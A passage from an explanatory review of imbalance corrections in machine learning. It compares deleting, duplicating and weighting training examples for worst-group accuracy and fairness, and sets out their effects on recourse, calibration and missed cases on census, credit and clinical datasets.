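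On Waterbirds, combining deletion with extra sampling worked best when the larger class was first cut to twice the size of the smaller one, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%. On CivilComments, the best ratio was 3 to 1, with an accuracy of 77.6%. On CelebA, full deletion alone was better than the combination, with an accuracy of 74.1%.

### Weighted losses and weighted sampling

Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each batch. Weighted losses and weighted sampling have the same average effect, but they can behave differently under this method. *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that weighted losses make the adjustments more erratic.

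In one example, group 2 makes up 10% of the data but should make up 60%, so a weighted loss gives each of its members a weight of 6. If training uses one data point at a time, one step in ten uses group 2, and that step is six times its normal size. Weighted sampling selects group 2 in six steps out of ten, each of normal size. Group 2's average contribution is 0.6 in both cases, but its average squared contribution is 3.6 with a weighted loss and 0.6 with weighted sampling.

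Large steps can push a model away from a good solution. An and colleagues analyse a model with one parameter and two possible solutions. The better one suits group 2, and the other suits group 1. Their conditions for staying near a solution reduce to a simple rule:

learning rate ≤ 2 / weight.

With a weighted loss, group 2 has a weight of 6, so the better solution is stable only at learning rates up to 0.33. Group 1 has a weight of 0.44, so the worse solution is stable up to 4.5. With weighted sampling, both solutions are stable up to 2. In a simulation with a learning rate of 0.5, training with a weighted loss started near the better solution but soon moved to the worse one, while training with weighted sampling stayed near the better one.

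The rule applies to this simple model but not directly to a neural network, where larger batches average out some of the variation. Still, it suggests that an engineer who adds large weights should also consider a lower learning rate, and it shows why comparing the two methods at a single learning rate can understate how well weighted losses perform.

That problem affects one of the paper's own experiments. An and colleagues trained a small network to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account. Only 4,640 of about 41,000 did. The network scored a customer who opened an account above one who didn't 95.2% of the time with extra sampling of the rare class, 93.1% with a weighted loss and 92.8% with neither. But both methods used the same default settings, so a learning rate chosen for the weighted loss might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also didn't test deletion, which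 An and colleagues avoided because it discards useful data.

Weighted sampling has the same problem when the model fits the training data perfectly, because it only adds copies of existing examples, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary. This is consistent with the results of LaBonte and colleagues, in which both methods collapsed in long training runs. The choice between them matters most in shorter runs, where stability affects how good a solution training reaches.

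### When weights still work

Early stopping works because it ends training before the model becomes very steep. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, has a similar effect because it limits how steep the model can become. In the test-score example, keeping s at 0.5 would preserve the 1.4-point shift no matter how long training lasted.

Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restored part of the effect of reweighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not, probably because it lacks this penalty. Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty on their CelebA networks 1,000 times stronger, so that even large networks no longer fitted all the training data. In large networks trained with reweighting, worst-group error fell substantially, though average error rose. A small network still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA.

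Byrd and Lipton point out that, under regularisation, the influence of a weight depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection with group sizes. An engineer therefore has to tune the weight and the penalty together. Early stopping has the same drawback, and choosing the stopping point also requires validation data with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 17.2 points for weighted sampling and 10.4 for deletion.

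A different loss can prevent this problem. The logarithmic loss falls exponentially as an example gets further from the boundary, which is why the nearest examples dominate. Wang and colleagues propose a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1 divided by the distance, so that more distant examples and the weights continue to affect the boundary. In the test-score example, a weight of 4 would move the cut-off from about 71 to about 67, where it would stay as the model became steeper.

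The standard weights may be too small for this loss. Wang and colleagues analyse two classes of unequal size in data with many more features than examples. They prove that the error becomes small when the weight is about the cube of the ratio between the classes, so a ratio of 10 to 1 calls for a weight of about 1,000. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one-eighth in the same setting. In tests on CelebA and an imbalanced set of photographs, classifiers trained with this loss were up to 9 points more accurate than those trained with a weighted logarithmic loss.

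Retraining only the last layer also avoids the problem. This layer has relatively few parameters, and engineers usually retrain it on data the network has not seen, so it often cannot fit every example. Weights then remain effective, although the formula from Stromberg and colleagues gives stronger weights than usual when examples are scarce.

In a test on CelebA, straight hair was the smaller class, at 21% of the photographs. The last layer receives hundreds of features, but three combinations of them captured 99% of the variation, so the formula used three as the effective number of features. With 20 photographs for retraining, the formula raises the weight from the standard 3.8 to 5.3, which greatly reduced the error of the worse-off class. With 1,000 photographs, it gives almost exactly the standard weight, although a different weight worked slightly better in practice. Counting features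 this way is a rule of thumb, so the formula's result is better used as a starting point for tuning than as a final answer.

A recent image experiment also found that the standard weights can be too small. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) raises the sampling weights to a power, where a power of 1 leaves them unchanged. Worst-group accuracy was highest at a power of about 1.8 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA. Higher powers made training unstable because the rare groups appeared too often. The best power probably also depends on the rest of the training method, since the paper combines weighted sampling with a separate technique for removing bias.

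### Larger pretrained models

The finding that larger networks do worse on rare groups does not hold for all pretrained models. Sagawa and colleagues trained their CelebA networks with reweighting and varied only the width. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters, and chose the best way to balance the classes for each dataset. With that method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points in models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 points in those that did not. With no balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better and sometimes did worse, especially on CivilComments.

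Some language datasets are also too hard for these models to fit completely. In these experiments, even the largest BERT model didn't fit all of MultiNLI. The theory about models that fit their training data perfectly therefore doesn't apply directly, and the weights can still have some effect.

Pretraining may also make deleting examples less harmful, because the model has already learned general features from other data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes work from 2024 in which fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset produced much more robust models than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one. That result shows that balance helps, but it doesn't show whether deletion works better than reweighting on the same data.

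## What do tests on census, credit and health records show?

Most tests on census, credit and health records use Kamiran–Calders weights. The weights usually bring the groups' rates of favourable predictions closer together, often with little loss of accuracy, but the effect depends on the learning algorithm and the fairness measure. These tests compare weighting with no treatment, with relabelling, or with sampling that duplicates records. None includes downsampling by itself, so they don't show whether deleting records works better than weighting them.

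### The 2012 experiments

Kamiran and Calders used three main datasets. The first holds US census records for 32,650 men and 16,192 women, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn that much, a difference of 19.45 percentage points. The second holds 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, and the task is to predict who has a prestigious occupation. The third, Communities and Crimes, describes 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict whether violent crime is high or low. The groups in this dataset are communities with larger and smaller Black populations.

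The experiments used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The team balanced only the training parts. The learners, all run with default settings, were a decision tree, naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each column as if the columns were independent) and nearest neighbours (which gives a person the majority class of the most similar people in the training data). Besides weighting, uniform sampling and preferential sampling, the team tested relabelling, which changes the recorded class of borderline people until the groups have equal rates.

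In the tests on US census data, discrimination was the difference between the rates at which men and women were predicted to have high incomes. Preferential sampling cut the decision tree's discrimination from 16.48 percentage points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. With a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier, discrimination fell from 17.93 points to 0.11. Weighting and uniform sampling kept accuracy high but removed less discrimination than preferential sampling or relabelling. On the other two datasets, discrimination also fell greatly with little loss of accuracy.

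Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, so the tree's 1.75-point loss in accuracy is more than a sixth of its advantage over that guess. Some loss is unavoidable, since even a perfect classifier would have to misclassify 19.45% of the women, or 6.4% of all the people, to predict high incomes at the same rate for both sexes.

Weighting left some discrimination because it equalises the share of high earners among men and women in the training data, but not in the classifier's predictions. For example, suppose 24% of each group has a high income after weighting, but high earners are easier to identify from the columns among men than among women. The classifier might then predict a high income for 20% of the men and 10% of the women.

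### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy barely fell in a much larger test on health records. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) studied 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid use disorder in the United States. They trained four kinds of model to predict whether a patient would drop out early and whether they would stay more than 180 days. They tested Kamiran–Calders weights but not downsampling.

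Weights based on race changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.3 points, depending on the model and outcome. But the models had little accuracy to lose. The best one predicted early dropout correctly for 62.6% of patients, while predicting dropout for everyone would have been correct for 54.1%.

Weighting greatly reduced false predictions of dropout for Black patients and somewhat increased them for White patients. Before weighting, the best model wrongly predicted dropout for about 57% of the Black patients who did not drop out and 30% of the White patients who did not, calculated from the published gap and ratio between the groups. After weighting, both rates were between 34% and 37%.

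Balancing group and class jointly reduced performance more. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several pre-processing methods on seven datasets. One method gave each person a weight inversely proportional to the frequency of their combination of group and class. The table shows its effect on a small neural network. "Ranking" is the chance that the network scored a random member of the favourable class above a random member of the other class. "Gap" combines the groups' differences in true and false positive rates.

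| Dataset and favourable class | Accuracy | Ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers who subscribe | 96.9% → 92.7% | 94.3% → 90.4% | 12.3 → 5.0 |
| German borrowers with good credit | 76.0% → 76.0% | 80.0% → 83.7% | 19.6 → 42.8 |
| Law students who pass | 90.6% → 77.1% | 86.9% → 87.1% | 16.0 → 13.3 |
| US census, high income | 84.2% → 80.3% | 89.6% → 89.1% | 20.2 → 10.9 |
| COMPAS, no reoffending | 62.0% → 59.2% | 65.6% → 63.0% | 28.2 → 7.6 |
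| Communities with less violent crime | 81.0% → 74.4% | 88.3% → 85.3% | 36.9 → 22.4 |
| Heavy users of medical care | 85.2% → 78.5% | 83.4% → 81.4% | 20.3 → 9.8 |

The gap narrowed on six of the seven datasets, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points on average. The exception, German credit, is small, so its figures are noisy.

Much of the loss in accuracy comes from equalising the classes, as the law student results show. Most of the students pass, and equalising the classes made the network predict failure too often. Its accuracy fell by 13.6 points, even though it ranked the students as well as before. Adjusting the cut-off could recover much of that accuracy, but it could also change the gap between the groups. Kamiran–Calders weights avoid this problem because they keep the original class ratio.

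### Why results differ between learners

In theory, weights have the same effect on any model that estimates probabilities well. They multiply the odds of the favourable class in each group by

w(1,g) / w(0,g).

Among the opioid patients, 43% of the Black patients and 38% of the White patients stayed for more than 180 days. The Kamiran–Calders weights are 0.90 for Black patients who stayed and 1.08 for Black patients who left, which multiplies Black patients' odds of staying by 0.83. A predicted chance of staying of 52% for a Black patient drops to 47%, below a cut-off of 50%. Even weights this close to one can change many decisions if many predictions are near the cut-off.

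Learners differ in how they can make this adjustment:

- **Logistic regression** can apply it almost directly if group membership is among its inputs, by shifting the scores of everyone in a group.
- **Decision trees** sort people into small sets, called leaves, and predict the majority class in each. Weights can tip a close majority or change how the tree divides people, but they cannot change the prediction of a leaf whose members all belong to one class.
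- **Nearest neighbours** has no training loss to weight, and common software for it does not accept weights. Sampling changes its data directly. With a single neighbour, though, exact copies make no difference, so only deletions matter. With seven neighbours, a duplicated person can cast two votes.

The opioid study shows that the best learner for weighting can change with the outcome, even on the same patients. The table gives the lower of the two racial groups' true positive rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates.

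| Learner | Early dropout | Staying over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.70 → 0.95 | 0.54 → 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.71 → 0.96 | 0.55 → 0.75 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.71 → 0.98 | 0.56 → 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.67 → 0.95 | 0.58 → 0.81 |

Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees. For early dropout, weighting worked about equally well with every learner. For long stays, it worked best with logistic regression, but mostly because the model then identified fewer of the Black patients who had long stays. The published figures imply that logistic regression correctly identified about 46% of Black and 25% of White long-stay patients before weighting, and about 28% of each group afterwards.

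An older comparison of five learners is less reliable. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tested Kamiran–Calders weights, but not downsampling, on the US census data and on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict reoffending. It concluded that weighting worked mainly for decision trees. But its weighted tree has a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 100%, which is not credible for predicting income. The tree's remaining gap between men and women, 19.1 points, also nearly equals the gap in actual incomes. These results suggest that the evaluation compared the true labels with themselves, or tested the tree on its own training data.

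Their figures for the other learners on the census data look more plausible:

| Learner | Gap in high-income predictions, men and women | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 33.5 → 8.6 points | 74.2% → 72.1% |
| Logistic regression | 35.8 → 7.1 points | 74.4% → 71.3% |
| Random forest | 37.8 → 13.9 points | 74.7% → 72.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.8 → 39.8 points | 73.9% → 73.9% |

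Weighting greatly reduced the gap for three learners and had no effect on nearest neighbours, as one would expect if the software ignored the weights. On COMPAS, however, the gap between racial groups for nearest neighbours grew from 21.4 to 34.3 points. Ignored weights could not have caused that increase, so something else must have differed between the runs. With a random forest on COMPAS, weighting reversed the gap, from 15.4 points in one direction to 14.6 in the other.

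More generally, Kamiran and Calders argue that pre-processing works best with unstable learners, whose predictions change a lot when the data change a little. They tested this by combining relabelling with a nearest-neighbour classifier and raising the number of neighbours from 1 to 19, which makes the learner more stable. Both accuracy and discrimination rose. An engineer who mainly wants low discrimination might therefore prefer an unstable learner, though the test did not cover weighting.

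### Weighting compared with sampling

*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of weighting and sampling on tabular data. It tests logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting on four credit datasets and the US census data. For each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, it reports the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the other group's.

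Weighting brought this ratio closer to 1 than uniform sampling did in 10 of the 15 cases. Most of the differences were small, and the study used a single split into training and test data, so this is weak evidence that weighting is better. In one case, a random forest on Taiwanese credit data, weighting lowered the ratio from 0.69 to 0.67, while uniform sampling raised it to 0.77.

Preferential sampling moved the ratios much further, which was not always an improvement. These are the results on the census data, with women's rate divided by men's:

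| Learner and measure | No treatment | Weighting | Uniform sampling | Preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, favourable predictions | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression, true positives | 0.93 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Random forest, favourable predictions | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Random forest, true positives | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.61 |
| Gradient boosting, favourable predictions | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
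| Gradient boosting, true positives | 0.92 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.70 |

Without treatment, the models correctly identified high-earning women almost as often as high-earning men. Preferential sampling nearly equalised the rates at which women and men were predicted to have high incomes, but the models then correctly identified high-earning women 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as high-earning men. The 2012 experiments compared only the rates of high-income predictions, so their results do not show that preferential sampling equalises true positive rates.

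Hastings Blow and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the same census data. Their logistic regression started with a true positive rate gap of 37.7 percentage points between men and women, and weighting reduced it to 2.9. The most likely reason for the different result is that they used a different cut-off for predicting a high income, since the size of the gap depends on the cut-off. An engineer should therefore choose the cut-off before judging whether weighting has helped.

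The cell sizes give a rough idea of how deletion would compare with weighting. On the US census data, the largest Kamiran–Calders weight is about 2.2, for high-earning women. Reaching the same target by deletion would leave about 22,300 of the 48,842 records, while weighting has an effective sample size of about 45,600. For long stays in the opioid data, the largest weight is 1.08, and deletion would keep about 340,000 of the 366,825 records. Losing those records is therefore unlikely to hurt deletion much, and any difference between the methods would probably come from how each learner handles weights.

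### Searching for better weights

Kamiran–Calders weights come from a fixed formula that does not depend on the learner. Saini and colleagues tested whether a search could find better weights. Their genetic algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight per cell. It keeps the sets that give the best combinations of predictive performance and fairness, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats this for 50 generations. The researchers compared the resulting weights with Kamiran–Calders weights and equal weights on 11 datasets, using only random forests.

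The evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets when the team measured accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when they replaced demographic parity with a measure based on false negative rates. Kamiran–Calders weights did not differ significantly from equal weights on either fairness measure.

The scoring may explain much of the apparent conflict between that last result and the large effects in other studies. For each method, the team trained 1,000 models per split of the data and scored the range of trade-offs they covered between accuracy and fairness. The evolved models used many different sets of weights, so they could cover a wide range. The Kamiran–Calders models differed only in their random seed and probably clustered around one trade-off. That cluster may score no higher than models trained without weights, even if it is fairer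 and only slightly less accurate, so the result does not show that the weights failed to narrow the gaps.

A search that rewards demographic parity can also find solutions that help nobody. Saini and colleagues give an example with two people in group A and four in group B. At first the model accepts three people from B and nobody from A. After reweighting, it accepts one person from B and still nobody from A. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25, and accuracy stays at 67%, but the model now rejects a qualified member of B and no member of A has gained.

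The study does not compare weighting with downsampling either. The team deleted examples to balance the classes in two hospital datasets on depression around childbirth before applying any of the three weighting methods.

### Effects on recourse

A rejected applicant may want to know what to change to be accepted, such as paying off part of a debt. Researchers call this recourse, and it can be harder for one group even when both groups have similar approval rates. Cavus and Yardimci generated 3,357 suggested changes, using up to 50 rejected people from each group in each test. They measured how much each person would have to change on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (every attribute changed across its full range).

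Without treatment, the disadvantaged groups had to move 0.0076 further on average. Weighting raised this gap to 0.0121 and uniform sampling to 0.0125. The differences between treatments were statistically significant but small on this scale. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that weighting moves the boundary into regions with few examples from the disadvantaged group, but they did not test this.

They recommend preferential sampling, which had smaller gaps between groups on two other measures: the number of attributes a person must change, and how far past the cut-off the suggested changes take them. Neither difference was statistically significant. The scoring also favours methods that overcorrect, because it counts extra effort for the disadvantaged group but records a zero when the other group has to do more.

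The method of searching for suggestions also affected the gap. Pointing each person to the most similar accepted applicant in the data put more of the burden on disadvantaged groups, possibly because they had fewer accepted examples nearby. A search that could construct new combinations of attributes brought the gaps in distance and in the number of changes close to zero. A lender could therefore make recourse more equal without retraining the classifier.

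## Who pays when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs?

Balancing gives every group the same base rate in the training data. If the true base rates differ, Kamiran–Calders weights and conditional balance both make a model underestimate risk in the group where the outcome is more common, so it misses more of that group's cases. The effect is largest when that group is small. Balancing that also makes positive and negative cases equally common reduces missed cases in every group when the outcome is rare, but it adds false alarms and makes predicted risks much too high.

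### How balancing changes predicted risk

With Kamiran–Calders weights, the factor w(1,g)/w(0,g), by which weighting multiplies a group's predicted odds, equals the odds of the outcome in the whole population divided by the odds in the group. Ionescu and colleagues therefore write the change in a member's log-odds as

logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1 | g),

where logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The formula moves every group towards the overall base rate. It holds in large samples for a correctly specified logistic regression that has no penalty on large parameters and includes group membership among its inputs.

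Suppose a disease affects 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority, and the minority makes up 20% of the population. The overall rate is 10.7%. Adjusting both groups to that rate lowers the minority's log-odds by 0.26 and raises the majority's by 0.08. The minority's change is larger because the majority makes up most of the population, so the overall rate is closer to the majority's rate.

The shift has the same effect as giving each group its own cut-off. If the weighted model flags anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the result is the same as using the unweighted model with a cut-off of 57% for the minority and 48% for the majority.

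### How many cases the shift costs

Ionescu and colleagues measured the effect in simulated data, where every label was correct. They generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six conditions, which varied one group's size and base rate. Three other features predicted the outcome, and none was related to group. They trained models with and without Kamiran–Calders weights on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

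In the condition that matches the example above, logistic regression's false negative rate for the minority (the share of true cases it misses) rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The majority's rate fell from about 41% to 39%. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority.

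Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. In a population of 10,000, these rates imply about 16 more missed cases among the 2,000 minority members and 17 fewer among the 8,000 majority members.

The table shows what happened to the group with the higher base rate in each condition where the rates differed.

| Size of that group | Base rates | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
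|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5%, 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5%, 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10%, 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10%, 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

Weighting works much as its users hope in the last row, where the minority has the lower base rate. The minority's false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by only 2.0.

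Weighting only halved the difference in how often the models flagged members of each group because the formula removes just the difference between the groups' overall base rates. That difference was about 0.34 in log-odds, but among people with the same other features, the groups' log-odds differed by 0.7, so about 0.36 remained.

The pattern held for all six classifiers the team tried. The minority's false negative rate rose by 3.9 points with gradient boosting, the smallest increase, and by 6.2 with penalised logistic regression, the largest. A single decision tree had almost no gap between the groups before weighting, but weighting created a 4.3-point gap against the minority.

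These figures depend on the design of the simulations. All the models used a 50% cut-off, and a different cut-off would change how many cases are close enough to it to be lost. The models also used group membership as an input. Clinical models often leave out race, so the shift can occur only through features correlated with race, and its effect on each group is harder to predict.

### Deletion has the same effect

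Ionescu and colleagues tested only weighting, but the same algebra applies to deletion. Under conditional balance, w(1,g)/w(0,g) is again the overall odds divided by the group's odds. Deleting examples to reach that target leaves the same ratio of cases to non-cases as weighting does.

For example, 10,000 people from the population above would include 270 cases and 1,730 non-cases in the minority, and 800 cases and 7,200 non-cases in the majority. Downsampling to conditional balance leaves about 207 cases and 1,730 non-cases in each group. It deletes 63 of the minority's cases and none of its non-cases, which lowers the minority's base rate from 13.5% to 10.7%. The harm therefore comes from the target of conditional balance, so deleting examples instead of weighting them would not avoid it. Deletion would also increase variance because it leaves a smaller dataset.

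The extra missed cases may be avoidable with a different target. Any target that makes group and class independent gives all groups a common base rate r and shifts each group's log-odds by logit r − logit P(Y=1 | g). If r is at least as high as the highest group's base rate, no group's log-odds decrease. In the example, giving the majority's cases a weight of 1.40 and everyone else a weight of 1 raises the majority's base rate to 13.5% and leaves the minority's predictions unchanged, but it produces more false alarms in the majority.

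The table shows the predicted risk that a person would need from the unbalanced model for the balanced model to flag them at 50%.

| Common base rate | How to reach it | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | Kamiran–Calders or conditional balance | 57% | 48% |
| 13.5% | Weight of 1.40 on the majority's cases | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | Joint balance or FairBalance | 13.5% | 10% |

### What happens when the classes are equal too

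Joint balance and FairBalance raise every group's base rate to one half. Each group's effective cut-off then equals its original base rate, so the model flags everyone whose risk is above their group's average. It misses far fewer cases in both groups but raises many more false alarms.

The model also loses its calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so 30% of the people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. After joint balance, a person with a true risk of 30% gets a predicted risk of 73% if they are in the minority and 79% if they are in the majority.

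In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested balancing classes without regard to group. They used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, about a fifth of which were malignant. With a cut-off of 50% predicted risk, logistic regression on the original data recognised 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. Balancing the classes changed these figures to about 70% and 75%. Keeping the original data and lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave about the same result. Balancing did not improve how well the models ranked patients by risk.

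The inflated risks could lead to unnecessary treatment. If doctors used the balanced models to refer every woman with a predicted risk of at least 30%, the result would be worse than referring nobody, given the balance of benefits and harms that a 30% cut-off implies.

If a fraction π of people have the outcome, equalising the classes should raise everyone's predicted log-odds by −logit π, and measured errors closely match this formula. Researchers measure the error with the calibration intercept, the amount they would have to add to the predicted log-odds to correct them on average. For the ovarian tumours, the formula gives an intercept of −1.44, and van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured values between −1.32 and −1.50.

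*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The researchers made the classes equal in size by deleting examples, duplicating them or generating synthetic ones. The table compares some of their intercepts with the values the formula gives.

| Outcome and model | Share with outcome | Formula | Deletion | Duplication |
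|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
| Surviving sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.53 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, gradient boosting | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 |
| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 |

The sepsis intercept is positive because most patients survived and balancing made survival look less likely than it was. The formula does not fit the data on weekly episodes of low blood sugar, where it gives −2.24 but the intercepts were about −1.0. Across all the datasets, balancing clearly improved the ranking of patients in only one case, a random forest whose calibration became much worse.

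In the last row of the table, duplication had less than a third of the expected effect. Duplicating examples works like weighting them, and both can have little effect on a flexible model that fits its training data closely, such as a large neural network.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reports a result that seems to favour weighting. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets and measured the average difference between predicted risks and observed rates. Deleting examples to equalise the classes raised this error from 5.2 points to 18.6, while class weights raised it only to 5.8. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the training data. But the weights also barely changed how well the models recognised the rare class (the F1 score went from 0.530 to 0.533), so they may have preserved calibration simply because they had little effect.

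On the most imbalanced dataset, which had 34 examples of the rare class, deletion raised the error from 0.8 to 39.5 points. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training sets, which had about 50 examples, because a comparison model trained on equally few examples did just as badly. But that model's training data were also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having little data from the effect of changing the base rate.

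### Correcting the predicted risks

An engineer who knows the true base rate can reverse the shift. If balancing changed the base rate from π to π′, the corrected risk is

p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × s],

where r = π/π′ and s = (1 − π)/(1 − π′). Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a correction for models trained on balanced data. It generally improved calibration without changing how well the models ranked patients.

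When groups have different base rates, the engineer must choose which rate to put into the formula. Using each group's own rate returns the 73% from the earlier example to 30%, but completely undoes the balancing. Using the overall rate of 10.7% for everyone, the same person gets 25% if they are in the minority and 32% if they are in the majority, the same risks that Kamiran–Calders weights would produce. The average risk looks right again, but the model underestimates the minority's risk. Checking calibration separately in each group would reveal this.

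The formula works only if balancing changed only the base rate. Synthetic examples also change what a typical member of the rare class looks like, and the formula gave no improvement in Liu's tests on such data. The formula can also be unreliable for tree-based models. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) report in *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* that these models' estimates of how common an outcome is depend on their settings and can be too high.

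The alternative is to learn the correction from data with the original base rate. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues adjusted only the intercept, which brought the average error close to zero in almost all their simulations. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts the model's scores into risks, and isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls. In Liu's tests, the calibration error after synthetic oversampling fell from 6.1 points to 2.1 with Platt scaling and 2.5 with isotonic regression.

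Neither method is certain to work. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling*, show that Platt scaling may be suitable after deletion if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data. Otherwise, they recommend fitting a more flexible curve to the log-odds. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025) also found that recalibration could not always repair the damage.

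### When the records undercount a group's cases

The argument so far assumes that the labels are correct. Ionescu and colleagues point out that weighting may help if they are wrong. For example, American women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to receive screening or treatment for postpartum depression, so medical records may miss more of their cases. If so, their recorded base rate is too low, and raising their predicted risk may correct the error.

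But the correction is only partial. Suppose the minority's true rate is 13.5%, but the records contain only half of its cases and so show a rate of 6.75%. The majority's recorded rate of 10% is accurate. Kamiran–Calders weights raise the minority's log-odds by 0.35, but undoing the undercount would take an increase of about 0.77 at the minority's average risk. The weights also lower the majority's log-odds by 0.07, although its records were right.

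Weighting can worsen the error caused by an undercount. If the minority's true rate were 20% but the records showed 13.5%, its recorded rate would still be above the majority's, so the weights would lower its predicted risk further below the true rate.

The weights depend only on recorded counts, so they are the same whether a group's low recorded rate is real or comes from missed diagnoses. Test data with the same undercount cannot be used to tell which is true, because a correct prediction for an undiagnosed woman counts as a false alarm. To find out, an engineer needs outside evidence, such as a survey that screens everyone the same way.

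Lending raises a similar problem when the labels record past approvals. If lenders rejected Black applicants who were as well qualified as White applicants they approved, a model that departs from those decisions may be fairer even though its measured accuracy falls. Lower accuracy is harder to defend this way if the labels record repayment, although repayment labels exist only for people who received a loan.

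### Does equalised odds require balancing?

Yu and colleagues argue that equalised odds requires the same weighted class ratio in every group, and they use this argument to explain the errors of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had a higher recorded rate of reoffending than White defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated White defendants as low-risk more often than Black defendants.

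The argument does not apply to a perfect model. The equation behind it balances errors on positive examples against errors on negative ones, and a perfect model makes neither, so the equation holds for any weights. The requirement does apply to imperfect models, but it concerns their average scores, whereas equalised odds depends on their decisions.

Yu and colleagues tested logistic regression on eight datasets. The table shows median results over 30 random splits. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest true positive rates among the groups. In four of the datasets, the groups were combinations of two attributes. "KC" stands for Kamiran–Calders weights.

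| Dataset | Gap, no weights | Gap, KC | Gap, FairBalance | Accuracy, no weights | Accuracy, KC | Accuracy, FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 19 | 17 | 8 | 85% | 84% | 81% |
| COMPAS | 23 | 11 | 7 | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| Heart disease | 11 | 9 | 9 | 83% | 84% | 83% |
| Bank marketing | 13 | 9 | 7 | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| German credit | 25 | 12 | 21 | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| Credit card default | 4 | 1 | 17 | 81% | 81% | 69% |
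| Portuguese grades | 4 | 2 | 4 | 92% | 91% | 89% |
| Mathematics grades | 5 | 3 | 3 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Kamiran–Calders weights narrowed the gap on all eight datasets and lowered accuracy by at most one point. FairBalance narrowed the gap more on three datasets and less on two, and on credit card default it widened the gap from 4 points to 17. FairBalance did best overall on the measure it was designed for, the average odds difference computed from scores, but that measure can be small even when decisions differ greatly between groups.

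In the credit card data, FairBalance cut the gap between groups in the average scores of people who did not default from 8 points to 2. Without weights, the model probably predicted "no default" for almost everyone, which gave every group a high true positive rate. Equalising the classes moved the cut-off into a range where many more people scored, so small differences between the groups changed many more decisions.

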